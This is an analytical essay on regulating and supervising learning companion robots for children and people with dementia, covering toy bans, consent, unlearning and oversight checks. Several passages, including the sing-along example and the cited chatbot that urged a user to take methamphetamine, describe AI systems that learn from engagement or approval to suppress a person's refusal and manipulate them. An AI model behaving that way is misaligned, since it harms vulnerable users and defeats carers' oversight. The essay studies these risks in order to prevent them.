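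The amendment also narrowed enforcement. The first version let the attorney general sue any person who broke the law, while the final one refers to an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides an AI companion in a toy. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the ban applies to both online and physical shops. The law forbids shops to sell the toys, but a court may have to decide whether a shop that only stocks a talking bear "provides" the companion inside it and is therefore an operator.

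### Conversation, data or learning

Whether a toy falls under either ban depends mainly on conversation and companionship. New York also requires memory. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) counts a product as a companion only if it retains information about the user to personalise the interaction and encourage further engagement. That is close to local learning, but a toy must also meet two other conditions to be covered. Neither ban restricts what a company does with children's data or mentions learning from feedback.

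A toy seal that learned to whimper whenever a child put it down would be legal in both states, because it cannot hold a conversation. A talking bear could be illegal in California even if it never learned anything from its users. In New York, a manufacturer might avoid the ban by removing the bear's unprompted emotional questions, while still letting it store everything the child said.

New York's definition covers systems "designed to" simulate a relationship in these ways, which also leaves unclear whether it covers a robot that learns to do so after it is sold. Suppose a toy doesn't ask children how they feel when it is first sold, but later learns that such questions keep them playing. The state could argue that the manufacturer designed the toy to find whatever held a child's attention. The manufacturer could reply that it didn't design the toy to ask those questions.

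The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis cites an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot encouraged a taxi driver to take methamphetamine. The behaviour came from training on users' approval, but the committee presents it as a danger of chatbots that know a user's habits. The law does not restrict such training in any product except toys that contain companion chatbots.

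### Classroom robots and care robots

Neither law has an exception for schools, so a classroom robot's status depends on whether it is a toy. New York uses the federal definition, which GovInfo's *Title 15* limits to consumer products meant for a child of 12 or under to use in play. According to the copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile, the factors for deciding this include the manufacturer's statement, if it is reasonable, and how the product is advertised and commonly recognised. A humanoid robot that a company sells to schools for language lessons is probably not a toy, even if the lesson is a game. To be covered, it would also have to act as a companion, which the robot in the French vocabulary study did not.

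A reading robot for families is a harder case. Calling it a tutor may not exempt it if the manufacturer advertises it as a child's new best friend. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California, which supported the bill, said that it would not prohibit educational technology. The Reason Foundation, in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), feared that the bill would cover tutoring tools with elements of play. The bill then applied to products for anyone under 18. The final age limit of 16 reduces this problem but does not remove it for younger children.

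Neither ban covers robots for adults. A company that could no longer sell its talking bear to children might repackage it as a companion for people with dementia, and the bear could still remember, ask about feelings and encourage attachment. New packaging might not be enough if the bear were still recognisably a child's toy, but a company would be free to sell one designed for older adults.

The bans also apply only to manufacture and sale, so a child who received a chatbot toy for Christmas in 2026 can keep using it. If the toy learns from its users, it can go on learning after the ban begins.

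### The case for and against the bans

Supporters argue that the toys went on sale before anyone had shown they were safe. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the California bill, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that young children tend to believe that conversational AI has human-like knowledge and intentions, and may follow its advice even when it is wrong. The pediatricians added that children may become emotionally dependent on a machine that imitates empathy. The Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes gives the example of Miko, a small robot for children. When a tester who liked jumping off a bunk bed asked where else to jump from, Miko suggested a tree, a roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe.

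In some tests, toys behaved in ways similar to what a robot might learn from a child's reactions. Hughes describes a November 2026 report by the US Public Interest Research Group in which some toys acted upset when a child had to leave, and safety limits weakened in longer conversations. This shows that toys already pressure children to stay, but not that the toys learned to do so from children.

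Manufacturers promote the toys as educational, but no toy company appears on the Californian committee's list of the bill's opponents. Most of the arguments against it came from other groups. The Civil Justice Association of California objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits. Retailers wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final law does not include that condition. The Reason Foundation argued that companies have no reason to compete on safety if even the safest chatbot toy is illegal.

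Hinduja (2026) argues more convincingly, in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, that researchers know very little about how children use these toys and that a ban will keep it that way. Hinduja prefers public scrutiny and cites Kumma, a talking teddy bear that told testers where to find knives and discussed sex. Its manufacturer withdrew it and carried out a safety audit after the tests became public.

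Later tests weaken the case for this preference for scrutiny. A year after the Kumma case, reporters found that a plush cat marketed for children as young as three described massacres and rape (Cluley, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). Three large retailers said they would stop selling it. Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, tested five toys and found that all five undermined human relationships, for example by claiming to love the user or promising to keep secrets. Public criticism can evidently get a bad product taken off sale, but only after it has been available to children.

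Hinduja is right about the missing evidence, and New York made the problem worse by dropping its study. The bans still allow researchers to study toys that families already own, or to build robots that are not toys. But New York forbids anyone to "distribute" a chatbot toy, with no exception for research. A university would need legal advice before lending such toys to families, even if its ethics board had approved the study.

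Other American lawmakers have tried to regulate AI toys. By June 2026, a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill and a Maryland bill had failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. In October 2026, Hughes reports, Hochul also signed a New York law that stops companies from offering children certain unsafe chatbot features, including those that foster emotional dependency. A rule on features addresses the danger of learning from approval more directly than a ban on one type of toy, but this one protects only minors.

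### What enforcement has reached

The FTC's 2025 case against Apitor, a Chinese company, applied COPPA to toy robots that children aged 6 to 14 program through an app. The government alleged that the Android app required users to share their location, and that another company's software inside the app collected it without parents' knowledge or consent. That company could use the data for any purpose, including advertising. The settlement imposed a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because Apitor could not pay, and required Apitor to make sure that outside software in its products complied with COPPA.

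The FTC's complaint against Apitor concerned the collection of children's locations, not how the robot behaved or anything it might have learned, so the same complaint could have been made about a drawing app. If Apitor had sold a robot that learned on its own chip how to keep a child playing, and had never collected the child's location, the FTC would have had no similar case under COPPA.

An earlier case dealt more directly with training. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for years and had not properly honoured parents' requests to delete data. The government objected to Amazon keeping the recordings to improve its speech recognition. The case is useful against a manufacturer that stores conversations indefinitely in case they help with a future model, but it would not stop one that obtained consent, trained its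 model promptly and then deleted the recordings.

Insecure storage is a more immediate risk. Cluley describes how Bondu, which makes AI toys, left about 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations open to anyone with a Gmail account. They included names, dates of birth and family details. Even if all the parents had given valid consent, none of them would have agreed to this exposure. Bondu could fix the flaw and delete the transcripts, but a company that has already trained a model on such conversations may have to delete the model too. The FTC has in some cases ordered companies to delete both models and data.

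## Refusing, stopping and withdrawing what the robot has learned

A woman with dementia who welcomed a companion robot in March may turn away from it in June. She may want it to leave for the afternoon, to stop learning from her, or to delete what it has already learned. The robot can leave and still keep everything it has learned from her. Turning away is good evidence that she wants it to leave, but weak evidence about whether she wants it to stop learning or delete what it has learned.

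### Asking again

Many dementia researchers use "process consent", which means seeking consent repeatedly because capacity can fluctuate. *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* traces the concept to Dewing, whose principles include spending time getting to know the person. Casey, Barrett and colleagues (2020) used process consent in *The Perceptions of People with Dementia and Key Stakeholders*, a study of the robot MARIO in Ireland, Italy and the UK. The 38 people with dementia had 195 sessions, about five each, and the researchers checked consent before every session, which nobody could do for a robot that is on all day in someone's living room.

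For long studies in which participants are likely to decline cognitively, *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* (Largent, Morain and Karlawish, 2026) recommends watching whether each person is still able and willing to take part, rather than testing capacity on a schedule. If a participant starts having trouble with the procedures, the researchers assess her capacity. If she has lost it, they ask a proxy for consent, ideally one they identified when she enrolled.

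This advice suits a study whose procedures stay the same. If the robot learns a new kind of behaviour, that should also prompt a fresh request, even if the woman manages just as well as before.

### What counts as refusal

Dissent requires much less of a person than consent does. Largent and colleagues explain that people can express it in words or behaviour, and generally need not give a reason or show they understand the study. Researchers may try to relieve whatever is upsetting the person, but may not coax her into continuing. If she still objects, her dissent should usually prevail, even over a willing proxy. The main exception, much as in *The Belmont Report*, is when the study offers her a direct benefit unavailable elsewhere, which a companion robot will rarely provide.

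It can be hard to tell whether a particular act is dissent. A man who walks out of the room may be refusing the robot, or he may be agitated for some other reason. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* describes a disagreement among researchers who study robot animals. Many treat residents' fear or anger as symptoms of illness, while others see signs of an unmet need, such as the need for company. Staff can take the robot away first and look for the cause afterwards, because a lost session does little harm.

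Some research teams have made this caution a rule. For *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, a Swedish study of how carers help people move, researchers asked for assent close to the time of each video recording. They left out anyone whose wishes were unclear or who seemed more anxious. In *Principles and Strategies of Interviewing People with Advanced Dementia*, Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025) used a protocol under which the interviewer would pause, assess the situation or withdraw at any sign of distress, discomfort or fatigue. They also asked carers to speak up if they noticed any.

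*Nurturing Attentiveness* (Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, filmed carers helping 14 people with advanced dementia to wash, dress or clean their teeth. The researchers identified refusals using a scale of 13 behaviours, including turning away, pushing away, saying no and clenching the mouth, and found them in 32% of the five-minute sections of film. Two researchers rated 26 of the 44 sections separately. They agreed closely on how long the behaviours lasted (an average kappa of 0.91) and less closely on how intense they were (0.73).

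Trained observers with a checklist can recognise refusal fairly consistently from a recording. Carers in the middle of a task sometimes found the person's communication hard to interpret and continued. They had some reason to continue with necessary care such as cleaning teeth, but there is no comparable reason for a robot to continue a conversation when someone may be refusing.

Somebody also has to be present to recognise dissent. Hung and colleagues, whose staff watched Mr Lee for signs of discomfort, left a Paro seal at a care home after their project ended. When they came to collect it, they found that staff had been leaving residents unsupervised with it.

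### Whether a robot could recognise refusal

A robot could use ordinary sensors to detect some of the 13 behaviours, such as a push or, if its speech recognition works, a spoken "no". Detecting that someone has turned away or clenched their mouth requires a camera and software that can read the person's face and posture, and face analysis is less accurate for people with dementia.

Most of the related research concerns agitation, and much of it is at an early stage. *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia* cites a review of sensors for symptoms such as agitation, in which 16 of 34 studies were tests of concept, acceptability or feasibility. In *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings*, Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2025) combined wearable sensors with video in a pilot study of people with severe dementia.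 But an agitation detector can miss a refusal, because a person can refuse calmly.

The harm from a detector's mistakes depends on what the detector triggers. Suppose it catches 90% of the five-minute periods in which the woman refuses something and wrongly reports a refusal in 10% of the others. If she refuses something in 32% of periods, as in the filmed care, about 81% of its alarms will be right. If she refuses the robot in only 2% of periods, about 16% will be right. Kubota and colleagues warn that carers who receive many false alarms may stop reacting to them. But if an alarm only makes the robot back away, a false one means the woman loses a few minutes of conversation. A designer could therefore let the robot withdraw on weak evidence and call a carer only on strong evidence.

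Existing robots may not even back off when a person refuses. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) reports that two participants with dementia lost interest after two to four short rounds with a robot, and that one of them had shown resistance and agitation before the session began. The paper lists backing off and handing over to a carer as future work. A robot that watches for refusal only during the session would have missed that person's clearest objection.

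### A robot that learns to prevent refusal

A robot rewarded for engagement may learn to stop people from showing the signs that count as refusal. Suppose it earns one point for every minute a woman stays with it. When she begins to turn away, it can leave and earn nothing more, or it can play her late husband's favourite song, which keeps her there another ten minutes 60% of the time. Playing the song earns six points on average, so the robot learns to play it. A carer who counts refusals will then see fewer.

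Penalising the robot for refusals would make this worse. If the robot loses five points for each refusal, leaving scores −5, while playing the song scores an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4. The song's advantage over leaving grows from six points to nine.

A designer could instead give the robot six points for leaving at once, so that it gains nothing by playing the song. But if the robot gets too many points for leaving, it may learn to annoy her to collect them. A fixed rule that the robot must leave when she turns away is simpler, and learning cannot weaken it. Even with this rule, the robot could learn to play the song a minute before she usually loses interest.

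This danger is an inference, and no study seems to have tested for it in people with dementia. The nearest evidence is the chatbot that was trained on simulated users' approval and learned to talk people out of booking. Robots that change their tone to win back a distracted listener could likewise override that person's wish to stop.

A system meant to soothe people could also hide their objections. *Real‐time detection of agitation in people with dementia* (Farina, Brewster and colleagues, 2025) describes RadioMe, a system that combines agitation detection with relaxing music and was installed in the homes of 20 people. Calming someone is usually kind, but if a robot used music to calm a woman who was upset by the robot, it would remove the evidence that she objected without addressing the cause.

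### Why deleting data is not withdrawal

Suppose the woman's daughter asks the manufacturer to remove one piece of feedback, and the company deletes it from its records. If her robot uses the school robot's updating rule, Q′ = Q + α(h − Q), the deletion doesn't change how it behaves. Let α be 0.5, and let Q, the estimate for asking about her old job, start at 0. The woman approves twice and then disapproves.

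| What the company does | After first signal (+1) | After second (+1) | After third (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| Deletes the record of the first signal | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| Retrains without the first signal | Left out | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The difference can affect what the robot does. Suppose its estimate for asking about her garden is −0.2. After the company deletes the record, the robot will still ask about her job, because the estimate for that is higher, at −0.125. After retraining, it will ask about the garden.

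With a small local table, the company can remove the signal exactly. A signal h followed by k later signals contributes α(1 − α)ᵏh to the estimate, which here is 0.5 × 0.25 × 1, or 0.125. Subtracting this from −0.125 gives −0.25, the same value that retraining gives. But the company needs to know what the signal was and how many came after it, so it must correct the table before it deletes the record.

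Old feedback also loses influence automatically as new feedback arrives. After ten more signals about the same question, the first would contribute only about 0.0001 to the estimate. But if the robot stops asking the question, the estimate does not change.

Even exact removal of a signal does not recreate what would have happened without it. Without that first approval, the robot might have asked about something else, and the woman's later reactions would have been different. If she wants to withdraw completely from local learning, the company can reset the whole table to zero.

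### Removing data from a shared neural network

A neural network stores what it learns in a large number of weights, and each training example can change many of them. Each change depends on the changes before it, so one family's influence becomes mixed with everyone else's. The company has no simple formula for removing that influence. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the network from scratch without that family's data, which may be very expensive.

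Splitting the data can reduce the amount of retraining needed when a family withdraws. A company might divide its households into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If one family withdraws, the company retrains only the model for that family's group. But if 30 randomly placed families withdraw in a month, the company has to retrain about 16 of the 20 models on average, which removes most of the benefit. Each model also learns from fewer people, which may make it less accurate.

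Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the network behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. This takes less computation but is harder to check. In experiments on language models, researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned material by training the models a little further. A robot that no longer mentions a woman's first marriage may therefore still have her answers in its weights.

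Companies may store users' preferences in a model's weights because training the weights can make its predictions more accurate. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a text assistant that writes down its guesses about a user in ordinary sentences, each with a confidence score from 1 to 5. A person could read this list and delete a line. In a test of predicting which flights users would choose, giving three models the list raised their accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. Training the weights as well raised it by about 30 points over the original models. Some of that gain probably came from learning the task in general rather than any one person's tastes, but manufacturers would still have a reason to train the weights. Deleting a line from the list afterwards would not undo that training.

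A sensible compromise for a companion robot would be to keep each person's preferences in a separate local file or table, and train the shared model only on data from people who have agreed to that. The robot might personalise less well, but the user could withdraw from local learning at any time without anyone retraining a network.

### Orders to delete models

The table lists five American orders. State attorneys general cited the Everalbum and WW/Kurbo orders as precedents in a bankruptcy case that Jones (2026) describes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

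| Company and year | What the order required |
|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app (2021) | Destroy models and algorithms built with biometric information from the app |
| WW and Kurbo, a weight-loss programme (2022) | Destroy specified children's data, and models or algorithms built with information collected from children under 13 |
| Edmodo, a platform for schools (2023) | Delete models or algorithms built with children's information collected without consent from a parent or authorisation from a school |
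| Amazon Alexa (2023) | Delete inactive child accounts, and stop using voice and location data that users had asked to delete to create or improve products |
| Rite Aid, a chain of pharmacies (2023) | Delete facial recognition images and any algorithms developed with them |

The Alexa order restricted Amazon's future use of the data, while the Kurbo order covered existing models. For a robot that has been learning from a child for a year, the Kurbo approach comes much closer to real withdrawal. It is also a heavier punishment, because a company can lose a model trained mostly on other people's data if it collected one group's data unlawfully. That may be fair when a company has ignored parental consent, but it would be harsh if a single user had changed her mind.

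Outsiders can verify little of this. Everalbum had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement to the Federal Trade Commission. A company can be penalized for lying in such a statement, but parents still cannot check that no copy survives or that the company has not used the old model to train a new one. Good records of which data went into which model would make a destruction order easier to enforce.

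### When the company fails

Users may also lose control of their data if the company goes bankrupt. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. The attorneys general say its data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Smirks and Pangs, a company formed the day before Character.AI named it as the first bidder, offered $10 million. The deal put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

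Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai says that adults' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their characters and chat histories, but that under-18 users' accounts and associated data will not. The court still has to approve the sale. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete the sale around the end of that month.

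This is an improvement for children, but the sale also includes the AI models. Jones notes that Character.AI's own disclosure says it trains its models on users' interactions, and that Kentucky's attorney general accuses it of training them on minors' disclosures. If it did, the buyer may receive what the models learned from children without receiving the chats. The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied, so the court could ask to see them. Excluding under-18s' accounts may also miss children who gave a false age and people who have turned 18 since writing their messages.

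When a robot company closes, the child may lose the robot. Moxie, a talking robot for children aged five to ten, cost about $800 and relied on its maker Embodied's servers for conversation. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that a funding round had fallen through and that the robots would soon stop working. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Former staff later helped release software that let families run Moxie from a home computer, but setting it up took some technical skill.

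A closure like this takes away the companion but may leave the data in place. Before agreeing to a learning robot, a parent should therefore know whether it will work without the company, and what will happen to the data and models if the company is sold. In her introduction to the magazine feature *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?*, Rowlands (2026) asks whether companion toys for neurodivergent children can "deliver for the long haul".

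### Removing a robot from someone who is attached to it

Casey and colleagues prepared a plan for ending people's contact with the robot MARIO, because they expected this to be difficult for those who had spent longer with it. One woman with dementia asked where "the man" with the music had gone. When a researcher told her MARIO was in the day room, she said she would have gone with him if she had known. Her reply shows that people with dementia can miss a robot, though not that losing it harmed her.

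A person's attachment to the robot is a reason to take care when removing it, but a poor reason to let it keep learning. A woman's daughter can have the learning turned off while the robot stays, with the same voice and songs. Withdrawing from shared learning is easier still, because removing the woman's influence from other people's robots takes nothing away from her. If attachment could block that kind of withdrawal, manufacturers would benefit from making their robots harder to give up.

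Deciding what to do is harder when the robot has learned something harmful. If it has learned to make the woman it visits feel guilty, turning off further learning will not remove that behaviour. Resetting it completely may leave her with a companion that no longer seems to know her. If the robot stores the harmful behaviour separately from her harmless preferences, it would be better to delete only the behaviour. If it does not, her carers could gradually shorten its visits and replace them with something else she enjoys, unless the robot distresses her so much that it should be removed at once.

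### After the user's death

The robot may outlive its owner and still hold what it learned from her. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is running a study with older people in Canada on what should happen to companion robots and their data after the owner dies, and quotes her as saying, "We don't know the answers."

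The EU's GDPR does not cover dead people's data and leaves any rules to member states, so it does not settle whether a robot should keep what it learned from someone who has died. A widower might want to keep a robot that still asks the questions his wife liked, while their children might want it wiped because it has stored things she never told them. A care home might give it to the next resident. The robot's owner could prevent some of these disputes by recording her wishes while she has capacity, including whether a shared model may keep what it learned from her.

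## Supervising a robot that keeps learning

No ethics board reviews what a companion robot learns after a family or care home buys it, so its makers and users have to check that learning themselves. The table lists six checks in the order they would apply to a learned change.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the robot can learn | Dangers that someone foresaw, such as changing a dose of medicine | Harm from actions that are each allowed | The manufacturer, mostly once |
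| A test before the change takes effect | Faults, and any harm that the testers measure | Harm that nobody measures or that builds up slowly | The manufacturer, with staff if the test involves residents |
| Approval by a carer or clinician | Changes that clash with what they know about the person | Effects that the request leaves out | Staff, for every change |
| A readable log | Gradual changes over weeks | Anything that nobody reads | A nurse or relative, regularly |
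| Alerts | Measurable problems, fairly quickly | Problems that leave no data | Staff, whenever an alert goes off |
| Return to an earlier version | Any learned behaviour, once someone has noticed it | Harm already done, and the reason the robot learned the behaviour | The manufacturer stores versions, and staff decide when to use them |

### One change in a care home

Suppose a care home has companion robots for 20 residents. One resident, Edith, is 84 and has moderate dementia. Her robot chooses songs, topics of conversation and how fast to speak, and it earns a point for every minute she stays with it. In April it learns that she sings along for 40 minutes if it plays dance-band songs at 4.45 pm. When staff come at 5 pm to take residents to supper, Edith waves them away and later eats a sandwich alone.

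The manufacturer lets the robot learn about music and pace, but not about medication or physical force. It can enforce this by leaving the forbidden actions out of the robot's policy. Force is the harder case because it might sometimes prevent an injury. Kubota and colleagues discuss a person with dementia who climbs on an unsteady chair to reach a cupboard. A robot that had to wait for her approval might help too late, but Kubota and colleagues also cite a warning that restraining people could be "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". The manufacturer could program the robot to call staff at once, which requires neither force nor learning.

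These limits don't help Edith, because her robot has changed only the time at which it plays music. Nobody could check every permitted behaviour beforehand either, because 20 activities, three speaking speeds and 28 half-hour slots in a waking day give 1,680 combinations. A rule against starting an activity just before a meal would have prevented the problem, but someone would have had to think of it.

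The manufacturer could also require each change to pass a test before the robot adopts it. A computer simulation might show that the robot would play music too loudly or in the middle of the night. But if the simulation scores the robot by minutes of company, the sing-along will pass easily.

A trial with Edith could measure whether she goes to supper. Say she normally misses one supper in ten, and the sing-along raises this to four in ten. If staff try it for three evenings and reject it if she misses any supper, they have a 78% chance of catching the problem, but a 27% chance of rejecting a harmless change. If they try it for 14 evenings and reject it after four or more missed suppers, they have an 88% chance of catching the problem and a 4% chance of rejecting a harmless change. But if the sing-along is harmful, Edith will miss about four more suppers than usual during the longer trial.

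Next, a carer receives a request on a tablet to start dance music at 4.45 pm because Edith enjoys it. The carer, who knows Edith used to go dancing, approves. The carer would have refused a song from the funeral of Edith's husband, a problem no simulation could have identified. But the request does not mention supper. A better request would state that Edith is likely to stay until 5.25 pm and list what else happens in the home at that time.

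The log records that dance music has started at 4.45 pm since 12 April and that Edith now stays for 40 minutes instead of 15. Her daughter might read this in May and realise that the music clashes with supper. The log should record what the robot did rather than the robot's explanation, because the reasoning of the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained was a poor guide to what the chatbots did. The log will also contain private information, such as which questions make Edith cry, so the home has to decide who may read it.

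The home could set an alert for four missed suppers in a fortnight if staff record meals in a system the robot's software can read. At the rates above, the alert would go off wrongly in about 4% of fortnights for each resident who is eating normally. With ten such alerts for each of 20 residents, staff would get about nine false alarms a fortnight. That may be tolerable, but it limits how many alerts a home can usefully set.

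In June, a nurse restores the robot to its 11 April version. Edith starts going to supper again, but the robot also loses what it learned in May about speaking more slowly to her. It will probably relearn the sing-along, because it still earns a point for every minute she stays. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to change the reward or add a rule about mealtimes. If the robot contributes to shared learning, the manufacturer also has to check whether other residents' robots have picked up the habit. If a family withdraws consent, old stored versions may still contain what the family wanted removed.

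### Teaching the robot before it acts alone

A carer who approves a change on a tablet sees only a description of it. Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021), in *LEADOR*, propose that an expert, such as a therapist or teacher, should instead teach the robot in the place where it will work. LEADOR stands for Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots, and it has five steps:

1. The expert and the researchers study the setting and define the problem.
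2. They design the interaction and choose a robot.
3. They decide what the robot can sense and do, and how the expert will teach it.
4. Engineers build the system.
5. The expert teaches the robot while it works with real users.

At first the expert controls the robot completely. In both studies behind the method, the robot learned from the expert's choices and began to suggest actions, which the expert could accept or reject. Once the expert trusts it enough, the robot can act alone, and the expert can resume teaching at any time.

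In one study, a psychologist taught a small humanoid robot to encourage children playing a game about food chains. The study compared 75 children who had a passive, supervised or autonomous robot. After a teaching phase with 25 children, the robot had learned timing that an expert might struggle to describe, such as congratulating a child about two seconds after an animal in the game had eaten.

In the other study, a fitness instructor taught a robot to coach ten people through a running programme in a university gym. The instructor taught the robot in 151 of the 232 sessions. In another 32 sessions the robot acted on its own suggestions, and in the remaining 49 it followed fixed rules based on expert advice. Winkle and colleagues report that the robot behaved better after teaching than with the fixed rules.

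An activity leader who taught Edith's robot this way would probably be in the room at five o'clock and see her wave the staff away. But the school study provides no evidence about supervising a robot that keeps learning, because the researchers switched off the robot's learning before it acted alone. The study better supports a more cautious arrangement, in which the robot's policy stays fixed until an expert teaches it again.

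The method also raises a question about consent, because people in the gym knew that the instructor was supervising, but not how much he was teaching the robot during their sessions. Winkle and colleagues suggest that experts could teach openly instead, and cite evidence that people would still see the robot as a credible social partner. Someone with dementia, or her proxy, would need this openness to know who was shaping what the robot did. Winkle and colleagues also concede that neither study involved the intended users in the design, and suggest that an older person at home could teach a care robot herself, since she knows her own needs best.

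### How well people review a robot's suggestions

In both studies, the experts were still rejecting many of the robot's suggestions when the teaching ended. Yet they judged its behaviour favourably when it acted alone immediately afterwards.

The experts may have rejected acceptable suggestions because they would have chosen something else. The fitness instructor said that a suggestion could differ from what he would have said without being wrong. The experts may also have judged the robot too kindly at the end because they had put so much work into it. The instructor described it as "more of a colleague than a tool". Winkle and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the experts would have objected to those actions afterwards if they could not have rejected them at the time. A count of approvals and rejections is therefore weak evidence of how good a robot's suggestions are.

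A manufacturer could directly measure how well carers review a robot's requested changes by including some deliberately unsuitable ones, which the robot would never carry out. If carers approved 12 out of 20 of these, the home would know that they were catching only 40%. No study seems to have tried this with carers.

### Whether carers have time to supervise

Teaching the gym robot took about 15 sessions per person. At that rate, a home with 20 residents would need about 300 sessions, or 150 hours if each lasted half an hour. A robot that had learned from the first few residents might need less teaching for the rest. Staff would also spend two hours a day approving changes afterwards if each of the 20 robots made three requests a day and each request took two minutes.

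Carers may not have time to supervise a robot that keeps learning. Kubota and colleagues argue that monitoring an adaptive robot would add to carers' mental load. Tamir cites Wright's study of a Japanese nursing home, where robots failed to save labour and staff took on new tasks that involved more contact with the machines than with the residents. Tamir also cites a review in which nursing staff worried about keeping ultimate control over care robots and about the extra work of maintaining them. The staff also noted that nursing courses do not teach them how to use such technology.

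At home, one carer may have to supervise the robot alone. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Brenda and Brian Marquis, who have a wheeled robot from a University of New Hampshire pilot project. Brian, who is 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. The robot, which they call Robbie, comes into the living room several times a day. It asks whether he wants to exercise, shows him a video to follow, and prompts him to eat lunch or drink water. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. She turned to robots because they could not find enough home carers. If Robbie learned from Brian's answers, she would probably have to approve changes to its behaviour as well as care for him.

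Supervision can also make a robot more useful. As the exercise sessions in the gym became harder, the instructor spent longer stretching with each person afterwards, so he let the robot start warming up the next person while he finished. He could do this because he knew what to expect from the robot, which would be harder if it changed every day.

Carers' lack of time is a good reason not to ask them to approve every change, but it isn't a reason to drop the other checks, because limits, simulations and stored versions are mostly the manufacturer's work. Carers could review only the changes that affect meals, sleep, visitors or private subjects. If one request in 30 involved such a change, the two hours a day would fall to four minutes. However, the software would have to recognise these changes reliably. For example, it could flag Edith's sing-along only if it had the time of supper.

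### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices that use AI before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and how it will assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews this plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, though some other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

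The FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) wrote of an earlier version that such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

A plan for Edith's robot might let its speech vary between 90 and 150 words a minute, and require it to return to the old speed if she starts asking it to repeat itself more often. The manufacturer and the regulator would set these limits once, instead of leaving a carer to do it every day. But whoever writes the plan has to foresee what could go wrong. A plan that let the robot choose when to play music, and tested only whether residents stayed longer, would allow the sing-along. Writing a plan would be harder still for a robot that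 composes its own sentences with a language model, because nobody can list what it might learn to say.

Most companion robots probably fall outside this system. American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, so a robot sold to treat agitation in dementia could be a device, while the same robot sold for companionship probably would not be. A manufacturer could still write a similar plan voluntarily, and a care home could ask to see one before buying a robot.

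### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law deals with learning machines partly through rules on physical safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that it will then replace a 2006 directive. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, gave the same date in its account of a July 2026 amendment. Some older guides give 14 January, the date before a correction. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, EU countries may not block the sale of machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before the new rules apply.

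Under the regulation, an outside body must assess safety components that have "self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure safety functions, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A safety function is a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. If Edith's robot learned when to stop to avoid hitting her walking frame, that part of its software would probably need an outside assessment, but the part that learns which songs she likes would not.

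Manufacturers of self-evolving machines also have wider duties. According to CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, these manufacturers' risk assessments must cover how the machine behaves after it goes on the market, particularly where it moves and what tasks it performs. They must also ensure that the machine stores data each time its safety software makes a decision. The manufacturer of Edith's robot would therefore have to consider whether the robot might learn to wait in a doorway where she could trip over it, but it is much less clear that the manufacturer would have to consider whether the robot might make her miss supper.

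Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation does not explicitly define "self-evolving behaviour" and argues that the term covers far more than many technologists might assume. A broad reading might include software that a company trained before sale and then froze, while a narrow one would cover only machines that keep learning. Edith's robot keeps learning, so it would count under either reading if its learning affected safety.

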